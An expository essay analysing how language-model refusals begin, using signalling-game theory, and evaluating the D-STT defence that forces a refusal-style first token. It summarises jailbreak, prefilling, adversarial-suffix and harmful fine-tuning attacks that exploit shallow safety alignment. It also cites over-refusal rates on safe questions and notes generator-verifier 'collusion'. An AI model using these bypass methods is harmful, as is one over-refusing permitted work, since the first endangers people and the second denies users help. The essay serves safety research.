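# Can one token make a language model refuse? Refusal triggers read as signals

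## How a refusal is produced, and what a signalling game is

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Companies that offer such models as assistants train them to decline some requests, such as those for help with a bomb or a fraud, and the refusals tend to open with similar words, such as "I cannot" or "I apologize". *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this regularity in a defence called D-STT, which starts every reply with the usual first word of a refusal. In a signalling game, which economists and philosophers have long studied, one party's words or acts can reveal something that another party does not know. If the first word of a refusal is a move in such a game, one can ask how much it reveals about the request, and whether a hostile user can forge or suppress it.

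### Tokens, training and refusals

A model works with tokens: words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. From a prompt and whatever part of the reply already exists, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The usual notation is P(next token | prompt, tokens so far), where the bar means "given". Decoding is the step from these probabilities to an actual token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable one. Top-k decoding draws at random from the k most probable, and top-p from the smallest group whose probabilities together reach p. The program then appends the token to the text and repeats the computation, so that the probability of a three-token reply is a product:

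P(y₁, y₂, y₃ | prompt) = P(y₁ | prompt) × P(y₂ | prompt, y₁) × P(y₃ | prompt, y₁, y₂)

Each token becomes a condition on all later ones, and ordinary decoding never erases it. The formula also has no term for where a token came from. The operator (whoever runs the model) can replace a token the model would have chosen in the reply with another, and the computation continues from this forced token exactly as if decoding had produced it.

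A model trained on internet text can continue almost any text, including harmful requests. Safety training comes afterwards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare replies, and training makes the kind they prefer more probable. Direct preference optimization has the same aim but trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Both methods change P so that the tokens of a refusal become the likely continuation of a harmful prompt.

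Researchers define "refusal" differently. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) counts any response that withholds the information the user asked for, even one that looks helpful but offers only surface-level advice. The main measure in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) is narrower. It counts only replies that decline on the ground that the action is harmful or disallowed, which excludes replies that cite a missing ability. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) distinguishes flat refusals from explained ones, offers of a safer topic, and thin answers that never mention refusing. A refusal is therefore not the same as a refusal opening, which is the first one to four tokens of a reply that declines a request. "I cannot open that file" begins with the familiar words but may involve no judgement about harm. A page of vague safety advice may begin with "Great question"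 and still withhold everything the user asked for.

A disguised prompt, or jailbreak, is a harmful request written in a form that keeps the model from treating it as harmful. Some attackers write the disguise by hand, forbidding the model to use the phrases of a refusal or wrapping the request in a story within a story. Others use a program that adds strings of characters to the request until the model complies, or that has a second language model rewrite the request repeatedly. Changing the prompt changes every probability conditioned on it, including that of the first token in the reply.

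### Types, messages and beliefs

A signalling game, in the compact form given in Hasida's *Issues in Communication Game*, has two players, a sender and a receiver. Chance first draws a type t from a prior p(t) that both players know. The sender learns the type and sends a message m. The receiver sees the message but not the type, and chooses an action. Each player then gets a payoff that may depend on the type, the message and the action. In the case of refusal, the type is whether a request is harmful or benign, and the model's action is to answer or refuse.

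Between message and action the receiver forms a belief about the type, by Bayes' rule. If σ(m | t) is the probability that a sender of type t sends m, then

belief(t | m) = σ(m | t) p(t) ÷ Σ σ(m | t′) p(t′),

where the sum runs over all the types t′. Pawlick and Zhu (2015), in *Deception by Design*, state the conditions for an equilibrium, known in full as a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. No type of sender could do better with another message, in view of how the receiver responds. After each message, the receiver could not do better with another action, in view of the belief. And the beliefs obey Bayes' rule for every message that some type sends. For a message that nobody sends, the bottom of the fraction is zero and the receiver may believe anything.

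In an example with invented numbers, 100 of 1,000 prompts are harmful, and the first word of each reply is either "I" or "Sure". In a pooling pattern, all types send the same message. In a separating pattern, each type sends a different message, so the message reveals the type. In a partly separating pattern, the message changes the probability of each type but doesn't reveal the type with certainty.

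| Pattern | "I" on harmful prompts | "I" on benign prompts | Likelihood ratio of "I" | Harmful share after "I" | Harmful share after "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 100 of 100 | 900 of 900 | 1 | 10% | never sent |
| Partly separating | 90 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 18 | 67% | 1.2% |
| Separating | 100 of 100 | 0 of 900 | unlimited | 100% | 0% |

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a message comes from one type than from the other. In the partly separating row, "I" comes from 90% of harmful prompts and 5% of benign ones, so the ratio is 90 ÷ 5 = 18. By Bayes' rule, the odds after the message are the odds before it times the ratio. The odds of harm are 1 to 9 before the message and 18 to 9 after "I", which is a two-in-three chance. If only 10 of the 1,000 prompts were harmful, the ratio would still be 18, but the prior odds would be 1 to 99, and the chance of harm after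 "I" would be about 15%.

If an answer to a benign prompt is worth 1, an answer to a harmful prompt is worth −3, and a refusal is worth 0, then a receiver who sees only the first word should answer whenever the chance of harm is below a quarter. Under pooling that chance stays at 10%, so the receiver answers every prompt, including the harmful ones, for a total payoff of 900 − 300 = 600. Under partial separation the receiver refuses after "I" and answers after "Sure", for a total of 855 − 30 = 825. Full separation yields 900.

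In cheap talk, payoffs depend on the type and the action but not on the message, and nobody can check the message. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel founded the theory of cheap talk in 1982. Pawlick and Zhu's example is a network defender who labels each computer as a real system or a decoy. The attacker's payoff depends on what the computer is, and the defender loses nothing by changing the label. A costly signal lowers the sender's payoff, and it can distinguish the types if it does so more for those who should not send it, as education does in Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market.

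### Common interest and conflict

How a signalling game plays out depends largely on whether the sender and receiver want the same thing. The U.S. Army's *Paul Revere’s ride pioneers Army signal corps, military intelligence* describes a case where they did. Revere didn't know whether British troops would leave Boston by land or across the Charles River, so he arranged for one lantern to be hung in a church steeple if they went by land and two if they went by water. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis analysed such arrangements as solutions to coordination problems, in which each party does well only by fitting its choice to the other's. He first defined a convention as a regularity that everyone follows, expects the others to follow, and prefers to follow provided the others do.

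In Lewis's signalling game, the sender and receiver get the same payoff: 1 if the act suits the state of the world and 0 if it does not. With two states and two signals, there are two perfect solutions, since one lantern could just as well have meant water instead of land. The first word of a refusal is similarly arbitrary. If the people who wrote the training examples had begun their refusals with "No", that word would presumably now signal a refusal instead of "I".

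Agreement makes informative signals possible but doesn't guarantee them. *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* (Skyrms, 2008) models populations of senders and receivers in which more successful strategies spread. When one state is much more probable than the other, the population can settle into pooling, where receivers always take the act that suits the common state. Because receivers ignore the signals, senders have no reason to make them informative. Benign prompts far outnumber harmful ones in ordinary use, so pooling is a real risk in principle, though a developer can counter it by including many harmful requests in the training data.

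Signals can still carry information when the sender's and receiver's interests conflict. Kazıklı, Gezici and Yüksel (2026), in *Truth Revelation, Information Hiding, or Misinformation*, find that a sender whose aims match the receiver's reveals everything, while a sender with other aims may group states together in coarse messages or choose messages partly at random. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez (2013), in *Communication and Common Interest*, generated 1,500 random games with three states and free messages for each degree of common interest, then searched each game for an equilibrium in which the receiver acts on informative signals. The share of games with such an equilibrium rose steadily with common interest, but a few had one even where the two players ranked the receiver's acts in exactly opposite order in every state.

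### Pooling within a class

When there are three or more states, a signal can distinguish between some of them but not others. In an example Skyrms calls partial pooling, the sender uses one signal for state 1 and another for both states 2 and 3. Suppose the states are requests for a bread recipe, a phishing email and a forged prescription. A model that opens with "Sure" on the recipe and with "I" on the other two pools the phishing email with the prescription. The likelihood ratio of "I" between those two is 1, so nobody could tell from the opening which of them the user had asked for, but it completely separates both from the recipe.

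A model can thus pool harmful prompts, by opening its replies to them the same way, and still separate them from benign ones. Only the separation affects whether the opening reveals harm. Gu and colleagues document how similar a model's refusals are across harmful prompts, which is pooling within the harmful class. Whether the opening also pools harmful prompts with benign ones depends on how often benign prompts draw the same first word.

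### Three games around one reply

The roles of sender and receiver can be assigned in more than one way when a model refuses. In the *prompt game*, the user is the sender, the prompt is the message, and the model is the receiver, which answers or refuses. The user knows what the request is for. Benign users and the operator both want an answer, but a harmful user wants an answer that the operator would rather withhold. *Information Design in Cheap Talk* (2022) studies this mixture of interests, which it calls common interest in one state. The user can write any message with almost no effort.

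*Joint Optimization of Prompt Security and System Performance in Edge-Cloud LLM Systems* (2025) models security in a similar way, as a Bayesian game among benign users, malicious users and a defender, who must estimate which kind of user is present. It counts a malicious player who sends a benign prompt as a benign user for that round. The same convention suits the prompt game, where the type belongs to the request and one person may send requests of both types.

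The *opening game* takes place inside the model. The sender is the computation that processes the prompt and produces the first token, and the receiver is the computation that produces the rest of the reply. The type is whether the request is harmful, but the sender's choice of token depends only on the model's interpretation of the prompt, which can be wrong. The sender and receiver have common interests, as in Lewis's game, but only in the limited sense that one set of weights produces both parts and training scored the reply as a whole. The message is the first token, which the model writes. A user can write it only where the service lets users supply the beginning of a reply, which prefilling attacks exploit. But the user always writes the prompt, and can try to change the first token that way.

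A program can be treated as sending signals to itself, as people sometimes do. *Convention for One* (2026) describes Kate, who takes a pill in the night and later cannot remember whether she took it, so she starts tipping over the bottle as a sign that she has. Earlier Kate is the sender and later Kate is the receiver. She could just as well have used an upright bottle as the sign.

Computer scientists have also treated decoding as a signalling game. In *The Consensus Game*, Jacob, Shen and colleagues (2023) had a generator try to convey to a discriminator whether an answer was correct. With their procedure for finding approximate equilibria, LLaMA-7B beat the much larger LLaMA-65B and PaLM-540B on several benchmarks. *Truth or Deceit?* (2024) analyses a similar game between a generator and a verifier and proves that it has more than one equilibrium. In some equilibria, the generator and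 verifier agree, but their agreement is uncorrelated with correctness, which the paper calls collusion. In both works, the designers impose the game and compute its equilibria. Ordinary decoding has no such step, so nothing ensures that the first token and the rest of a reply are in equilibrium.

In the *forced-token game*, the operator is the sender, the forced first token is the message, and the rest of the reply is again the receiver. The sender's and receiver's interests agree, since the operator wants the same refusals and answers that the safety training rewarded. Only the operator can write the message, and no wording of the prompt can change it. But an operator who forces the same token on every reply chooses it without looking at the prompt, so the token carries no information about the prompt and the likelihood ratio is 1 by construction.

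*Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2024) contrasts cheap talk, where the sender cannot make a binding promise about how to signal, with Bayesian persuasion, where the sender commits to a rule in advance. The forced token is a case of commitment, because the software follows a fixed rule. That rule is uninformative, because it always produces the same word.

### Where the analogy strains

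In a signalling game, the receiver learns about the sender's type only from the message. In a language model's reply, each later token depends on the whole prompt as well as the first token. The second token, for example, has the distribution P(y₂ | prompt, y₁). Godfrey-Smith and Martínez can assume that acts carry no more information about the state than signals do, because their receivers learn about the state only through signals. That limit does not apply to a language model. After a forced "I", a reply may continue "cannot help with that" for one prompt and "would start with strong white flour" for another, even though the supposed signal is the same in both.

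Kate's case has the same difficulty in a milder form, since she could just remember the pill. *Convention for One* answers that remembering is often harder and less reliable than using the bottle. Only experiments can show whether something similar holds for a model, but it may if the first token fixes a judgement that the model would otherwise have to make again at later tokens.

Nothing in a model has to apply Bayes' rule, either. By itself this is a small departure, because signalling theory stopped depending on rational players some time ago. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* recounts that Lewis assumed both parties choose rationally, and that Skyrms replaced rational choice with natural selection or simple learning. In *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025), the receiver is little more than a pair of urns, one for each message. The balls in each urn stand for acts,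 and rewards change the mix. Such players need feedback but not beliefs, and a model with fixed weights gets no feedback until someone trains it again.

The invented numbers illustrate how the lack of feedback can matter. Suppose attackers learn to disguise their requests, so that only 10 of the 100 harmful prompts draw an "I", down from 90. The likelihood ratio falls from 18 to 2, and the harmful share after "I" falls from 67% to 18%, below the 25% at which refusing becomes the better choice. A Bayesian receiver who knew of the change would ignore the word, answer every prompt, and score 600. A receiver that keeps refusing after "I", as it was trained to do, scores 585. The difference is small here, but it can arise whenever attackers change how strongly the word indicates harm and the model's response to the word stays the same.

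A token's information and its influence therefore differ in a language model. The likelihood ratio between harmful and benign prompts measures the information. The influence is the change in the chance of a refusal when the prompt stays the same and the first token changes: P(refusal | prompt, "I") − P(refusal | prompt, "Sure"). A forced token has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 but can still turn an answer into a refusal, whereas in the textbook game a message with that ratio gives the receiver no reason to act differently.

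## The word that refusals naturally begin with

When the first token isn't forced, one can estimate the likelihood ratio of "I" by comparing how often replies to harmful prompts and replies to benign prompts begin with it. Researchers have published a good deal about how refusals begin, but much less about how ordinary answers do.

### Variety among refusals

Gu and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-chat, a safety-trained model from 2023, 50 harmful queries from AdvBench, a standard collection of such requests. Every refusal began with "I"; 96% began "I cannot fulfill" and the other 4% "I apologize". They then gave the model disguised versions of the queries while running each of four existing defences. "I" was the first word of every refusal under three of the defences and of 98% under the fourth. The words after "I" varied more. Under a defence that splits the prompt into different tokens, 26%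 of refusals began "I cannot fulfill" and 70% began "I apologize".

The wider count covers eight models. Each model generated two replies to each of 36 harmful queries from 18 categories, and GPT-4 judged whether each reply properly rejected the request. If a reply didn't, the model tried again until it produced a valid rejection, which gave 72 refusals per model. The last column below shows the entropy of the first word, H = −Σ p log₂ p, which measures how unpredictable the word is. A fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit.

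| Model | "I" | "As" | "It" | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 87.5% | 8.3% | 4.2% | 0.66 bits |
| Vicuna-7B | 86.1% | 4.2% | 9.7% | 0.70 bits |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Gemini-3.5-flash | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

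The samples are small enough that a model that began 4% of its refusals with another word would still produce 72 straight "I"s about one time in twenty. The choice of queries also matters. Llama-2 began every refusal with "I" on the AdvBench queries but only 87.5% of them on these, or 89.4% with five replies per query instead of two. Still, refusals vary little in their first word, and the newer models in the table vary less than the older ones.

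Low entropy in the first word of refusals doesn't show that the word distinguishes them from ordinary answers, since a model that opened every reply with "I" would also have zero entropy. Refusals with varied openings can still be distinguishable. If Llama-2 never begins an ordinary answer with "As", the 8.3% of its refusals that open that way are as recognisable as the rest.

Gu and colleagues infer from their table that advanced models compress complex safety decisions into a single initial token, but the table lacks the comparison with benign replies that this inference needs. It also excludes harmful prompts that a model answered, because the procedure kept regenerating until it had a refusal. The 87.5% for Llama-2 is therefore the share of refusals that begin with "I", and the share of all replies to harmful prompts that begin with "I" could be lower.

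### Adding the benign replies

Burdisso, Baroudi and colleagues (2025) provide part of the comparison in *SDialog*, which presents a toolkit for building and inspecting conversational programs. For one demonstration, they needed a quick way to detect refusals in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They gave the model harmful requests from four public collections and harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. They recorded the probability of every possible first token for each request, then averaged over the requests. A token's average probability equals the share of replies that would open with it if the model drew its first token at random from those probabilities, so it's the right quantity for a likelihood ratio.

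On harmful requests "I" averaged 0.95. On harmless ones the probability was spread over many words, and the highest average was 0.26, for "Here". Burdisso and colleagues don't give the figure for "I" on harmless requests, but it can't be higher than that of the top token. So

P("I" | harmful) ÷ P("I" | harmless) ≥ 0.95 ÷ 0.26 ≈ 3.7.

The unforced opening is thus at least partly separating, on these requests and this model. If 1% of prompts are harmful, the odds that a prompt is harmful after an "I" are at least 3.7 to 99, a probability of at least about 3.6%. If 10% are harmful, the probability is at least 29%. For harm to be more likely than not at the 1% rate, the likelihood ratio would have to exceed 99, which requires "I" to open fewer than about 1% of replies to harmless prompts. The SDialog figures don't rule that out, because 3.7 is only a lower bound on the ratio.

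Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) give counts for both groups in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, though their groups are different. They studied WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. They removed the answer options, rephrased the questions to stand alone, and had Llama-3.1-8B answer each one ten times and Qwen3-8B eight times. They checked how selective the first token was because they used it as a stand-in for refusal elsewhere in the paper. "I" opened 99.5% of Llama's 3,713 refusals and 1.7% of its 32,967 other replies, which more often began with "The" or "To". For Qwen, "I" or "As" opened 94.4% of 375 refusals and 0.8% of 28,969 other replies.

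| Source and model | What the opening predicts | Share when true | Share when false | Likelihood ratio | Probability after the opening, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burdisso and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | the prompt is harmful | 95% | at most 26% | at least 3.7 | at least 3.6% |
| Epifantsev and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | the reply is a refusal | 99.5% | 1.7% | 59 | 37% |
| Epifantsev and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | the reply is a refusal | 94.4% | 0.8% | 118 | 54% |

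In the sample, Llama refused 10% of the time, and about 87% of its replies that opened with "I" were refusals. Qwen's likelihood ratio is twice as high, but only about 60% of its replies that opened with "I" were refusals, because it refused just 1.3% of the time overall.

The two large ratios are probably somewhat inflated, because Epifantsev and colleagues identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot" and "I can't". A reply that declined in other words, and opened with a word other than "I", could have been counted as a non-refusal. This problem doesn't obviously affect the 1.7%, which shows that Llama-3.1 seldom opens an ordinary factual answer with "I".

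The word "I" alone is weak evidence of a refusal. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) compares the start of a reply with a list of known refusal openings. When the reply so far is only "I", the program treats it as a possible refusal and checks more of the reply before deciding.

### Harm is one thing, refusal another

Substituting the ratio of 59 for the 3.7 would be a mistake. All the WMDP questions concern hazardous knowledge, so the refused and the answered replies come from the same kind of prompt. The word indicates whether the model was about to refuse or answer, and the model answered these questions about 90% of the time.

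A rough calculation shows how far apart the two kinds of information can be. Over all the WMDP replies, refused or not, "I" opened about 11.6% of Llama's. Suppose that an innocuous science question draws an "I" as rarely as the answered WMDP questions did, 1.7% of the time. The likelihood ratio for hazardous against innocuous questions would then be 11.6 ÷ 1.7, or about 7, and an "I" would raise a 1% chance of hazard to only about 6%. The same word in the same model would be strong evidence of a refusal and modest evidence of a hazardous question. (Many of the WMDP questions are close to textbook material, and one could argue that answering them does little harm. That is a dispute about what the types should be, and the word doesn't help to settle it.)

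Models also refuse benign prompts. In *Do Stop Me Now*, Kainan and Zychlinski (2025) trained a simple classifier to sort about 3,000 chats by the probabilities of the first token in the reply. It gives each chat the most common label among the three most similar chats. One class, called "Refusal", consisted of chats ending in AdvBench requests; the others were ordinary conversation, greetings and thanks. The classifier was more than 99% accurate on three small models. But some ordinary chats sat close to the refusals, and in most of these the reply started like a refusal because the request was missing something the model needed to comply, such as an instruction to translate "the sentence below" with no sentence below it.

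Another of their tests used a request for a Black Forest cake recipe. When the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) forbade that recipe, the first-token probabilities moved towards the refusal group. The request was harmless, so the first token reflects a coming refusal whatever the reason for it.

Their high accuracy needs a qualification as well. The labels came from the source of each prompt, and AdvBench requests are blatantly harmful. Kainan and Zychlinski also used the probabilities of all possible first tokens, which contain more information than the one token that appears in the reply.

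Over-refusal limits how well an opening "I" can indicate a harmful prompt, and Gu and colleagues' data can be used to estimate that limit. They tested models on XSTest, whose 250 safe questions are worded in ways that tend to set off refusals. With no added defence, Llama-2 refused 41.2% of these and Qwen2.5 refused 2%. If Llama-2 begins these refusals with "I" as often as it does its others, then at least 36% of its replies to the safe questions begin with "I". The likelihood ratio then couldn't exceed 1 ÷ 0.36, or about 2.8, even if every harmful prompt drew an "I". The same reasoning gives a limit of 50 for Qwen2.5. A model that refuses fewer safe prompts can therefore have a more informative first word, even though its refusals look the same.

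The model's assessment of how harmful a prompt is mostly matches the prompt's real harmfulness when the request is blatant. The two differ on hazardous textbook questions, incomplete instructions and safe questions with alarming words, and in those cases the opening of the response follows the model's assessment.

### Why refusals came to open alike

This uniformity has a well-studied cause. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply, which they call shallow safety alignment. On HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Google's Gemma-7b-1.1-IT began 96.7% with "I am unable".

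To see where training had changed the models, Qi and colleagues compared each one with its base model, the version before safety training. They first had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo write harmful answers to the 330 instructions. They then fed each answer to both versions, token by token, and compared the probabilities that the two versions gave for the next token. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

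D = Σ P_trained(v) × log [P_trained(v) ÷ P_base(v)],

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two versions agree exactly and grows as they differ. The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer was under way, the trained model's predictions were close to those of the base model.

Qi and colleagues trace this to both stages of training. People who write example replies don't naturally write one that starts to help with a crime and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, the model earns rewards for replies it generates itself. Once it reliably starts with a refusal, it almost never generates a harmful beginning, so it gets almost no training on what to do after one. Gu and colleagues add that any refusal earns a high reward across harmful requests, so the model can learn one opening and use it for all of them.

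Some training objectives also favour a single form of refusal. *SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) trains a student model to imitate a teacher that refuses consistently, by minimising the divergence Σ P_student × log (P_student ÷ P_teacher). This divergence penalises the student heavily for using words that the teacher avoids, but only lightly for neglecting some of the words that the teacher uses. The student can therefore settle on one of several acceptable refusals, and Li and colleagues chose the objective partly because it favours a single explicit one.

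A refusal opening works even on models that have had no safety training. Qi and colleagues wrote various openings into the replies of two base models and had GPT-4 judge whether the completed replies were harmful:

| Opening written into the reply | Harmful replies, Llama-2-7B base | Harmful replies, Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| none | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
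| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |

A two-word opening cut Llama-2's rate of harmful replies by 52 percentage points. Qi and colleagues suggest that a base model has learned from ordinary text that people who write "I cannot" generally don't go on to do what they were asked. Safety training could then take a shortcut, since it would only have to make the opening probable. The model could complete the refusal mostly from its existing knowledge of English.

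This complicates the idea that the first word of a refusal is an arbitrary convention like Revere's lanterns. The word "I" is arbitrary, since it begins all sorts of sentences, but "I cannot" has a meaning that training didn't have to create. The experiment doesn't show how much influence "I" has on its own, because all the openings were at least two words long.

The shortcut also explains several weaknesses. When Qi and colleagues began the safety-trained models' replies with the first tokens of a harmful answer, the share of harmful completions rose quickly from near zero to more than 50% as they added tokens. Further training could also undo the safety training. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples of harmful instructions with harmful answers, and six weight updates raised its rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 87.9%. The largest changes were again at the first few tokens.

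The proposed remedy is to train the model on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. This training increased the divergence at later tokens and often made the model more robust to these attacks. A model trained this way may still begin its refusals with "I", and an observer could learn just as much from that word. But refusing would depend less on it, because the model could also refuse after a different start.

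### Reasoning models

The counts so far are mostly for models that start their answer straight away. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, often hidden from the user, before its answer, so its first generated token is part of the reasoning. The usual "I cannot", if it appears at all, comes hundreds or thousands of tokens later.

The first word of the reasoning is a nearly worthless signal of whether a model will refuse. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested whether it predicts refusals in four open models. They gave one classifier only the text of the first reasoning token, and another the model's internal state at that token, a long list of numbers from its last layer. They scored both by AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen refusal above a randomly chosen answer. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect classifier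 scores 1.

| Model | From the first word | From the internal state |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.60 | 0.94 |

For Olmo, predicting the outcome from the word gave a score of 0.500 with no measurable error, as would happen if the model began every chain of thought with the same word. In signaling terms, that is pooling. But the model's internal state at the same position already predicts the outcome well, and later computation can use that state without the word.

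The opening sentence of a model's reasoning can indicate whether it will refuse even when the first word doesn't. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, studied a small model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its larger R1. They took five opening sentences from the model's reasoning about a request for help with identity theft, and had it continue from each one 15 times. All five began "Okay, so". When the sentence went on "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft", the model refused every time. When the model was instead "trying to figure out" how someone might do it, the replies scored 0.98 on a scale where 1 is full compliance. A second model trained to imitate R1 responded to the two sentences in much the same way.

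Yamaguchi and colleagues chose such prompts because the outcome varied from one chain of thought to the next, so the example shows only what can happen. In GPT-OSS-20B, which had explicit safety training, the outcome on comparable prompts settled more gradually. But Ri and colleagues' results on a broad mix of prompts suggest that early settling is common. They cut off chains of thought at various points and generated several answers from each partial chain. Once a fifth of the reasoning was in place, answers generated from the same partial chain rarely differed on whether to refuse.

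Some models do change course at the very end of their reasoning. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) examines an internal measure of refusal at every token from the prompt to the end of the reasoning. In models that do poorly on safety tests, this measure drops sharply just before the answer begins. Better-aligned models, such as Phi and Qwen3-thinking, show little or no drop. When the experimenters cut the reasoning short in the poorly aligned models, the drop was smaller and the models refused more often. So a model can seem about to refuse during its reasoning and still begin its answer by complying.

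The familiar pattern seems to hold at the start of the visible answer. Kainan and Zychlinski inserted an empty block of reasoning into replies by DeepSeek-R1-8B and Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, then read the probabilities of the next token. From these probabilities, they could identify the refusal class almost perfectly, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 0.999 for both models. An empty block is artificial, though, so the result may not carry over to answers that follow real reasoning. Epifantsev and colleagues likewise turned off reasoning in Qwen3-8B before counting the openings of its replies.

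### Partial answers

A different change in training could weaken the signal in the visible answer too. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI describes a method that bases reward on the safety of the output instead of the intent behind the prompt. The model loses reward for unsafe content in proportion to its severity, and gains reward for helping, either directly or by offering a safer alternative. Compared with the earlier model o3, GPT-5 gave fewer outright refusals and more safe redirections and partial answers that leave out the actionable details. These replies can begin like any other answer.

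Gu and colleagues' count, in which GPT-5.1 opened all its refusals with "I", is not evidence to the contrary. They kept only replies that GPT-4 accepted as proper rejections, so their count would tend to exclude partial answers.

A broader survey suggests that open refusal is still the usual response to plainly harmful requests. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, put 200 such prompts to 16 models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models complied fully 17% of the time and partially 4% of the time. When they refused, they mostly did so explicitly, and typically called the request wrong or harmful. In 2% of cases a separate safety filter blocked the request, so the model's reply had no first word. The survey's categories also cover refusals that follow a substantive preface, and unstated refusals in which the model simply provides something else. Both kinds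 could begin with almost any word.

An invented case shows the effect on the likelihood ratio. Start with the SDialog figures, taking 0.26 as the share of harmless prompts that draw an "I", and suppose that new training turns half of the "I" replies to harmful prompts into partial answers with ordinary openings. The share of harmful prompts that draw an "I" falls from 95% to 47.5%, and the ratio falls from 3.7 to 1.8. If 1% of prompts are harmful, the harmful share among replies with other openings rises tenfold, from 0.07% to 0.7%. If the partial answers are safe, the model has become no more dangerous, but anyone who relies on the first word to spot harmful prompts will miss half of those they used to catch.

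## Forcing the same first token on every reply: the D-STT defence

Disguised prompts often work by changing how a reply begins. One common attack searches for extra text that makes the model open with "Sure", because a model that has started to comply usually continues. D-STT prevents this by having the operator write the first token, which the user cannot change. Gu and colleagues posted the method in May 2025 as *One Trigger Token Is Enough* and revised the paper in August 2025 and January 2026.

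### How the algorithm works

The operator prepares D-STT once for each model, using the 72 refusals described earlier. The share of these refusals that begin with each token becomes a probability distribution:

P_safety(y) = (number of the 72 refusals that begin with y) ÷ 72

P_safety always gives "I" for Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2, and occasionally "As" or "It" for Llama-2-7B-chat. The program then handles every prompt in the same way:

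1. It draws the first token of the reply, y₁, from P_safety.
2. It computes P(y₂ | prompt, y₁) and chooses the second token by ordinary decoding, which in the experiments was greedy.
3. It continues with ordinary decoding to the end of the reply.

D-STT doesn't need retraining or a second model. It increased the average time per token by 6% on Vicuna-7B and 2% on Llama-2. A sample of 72 refusals seems to be enough to estimate P_safety. When Gu and colleagues used 180 instead, the average attack success rate under D-STT stayed at 1% for Llama-2 and 15% for Qwen2.5.

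### Complete pooling

The program draws the first token without looking at the prompt, so

P(y₁ | harmful) = P(y₁ | benign) = P_safety(y₁),

and every possible first token has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1.

Llama-2's forced word is as unpredictable as the first word of its natural refusals, but an observer can't learn anything about the request from it, because the defence puts the same word at the start of every reply.

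Forcing the token also erases a signal that used to exist. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's unforced "I" was at least 3.7 times as likely on harmful requests as on harmless ones, but a monitor that reads only the first word of a D-STT reply learns nothing. Whatever the reply reveals about the request has to come later. In information theory, the total splits into two parts:

Info(type; reply) = Info(type; y₁) + Info(type; y₂, y₃, … | y₁)

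Under D-STT the first part is zero. The second part can still be large, as sample replies from Gu and colleagues illustrate. Asked how to wrap a present, Llama-2 began "I'm glad you asked!" Asked for actors who started on Broadway, Vicuna began "I can think of several famous actors". When a disguised prompt asked for a fake news story to stir up racial hatred, Llama-2 began "I cannot fulfill your request". All three replies start with "I" and differ at the next word.

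### Why the reply changes anyway

In the textbook signalling game, a receiver ignores a message if it knows the sender always sends it. A language model doesn't adjust this way. Its training ended while it still generated its own first words, and refusals then commonly began with "I". The operator now starts every reply with "I", but the model still responds to the word as it did before.

After a forced "I", the model therefore continues as it would have if it had chosen "I" itself. Suppose that disguising a prompt makes "I" an unlikely first token but does not much change what the model writes after it. Say, to use invented numbers, that the model samples 100 replies to the disguised prompt. Eighty-seven begin with "Sure" and comply. Thirteen begin with "I", and 12 of those refuse. The chance of a refusal is 12%, but if the operator forces "I", it rises to 12 ÷ 13, or 92%.

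A model asked for a bread recipe might rarely start its reply with "I", but it still helps when it does. If it is forced to start with "I", the user still gets a recipe.

This also means that one can't predict the effect of forcing a word by counting natural replies. About 87% of the replies that Llama-3.1 opened with "I" in the WMDP sample were refusals, but most of those replies were to questions the model was already inclined to refuse. Forcing "I" on every question would also apply it to the other questions, where it may lead into an ordinary answer.

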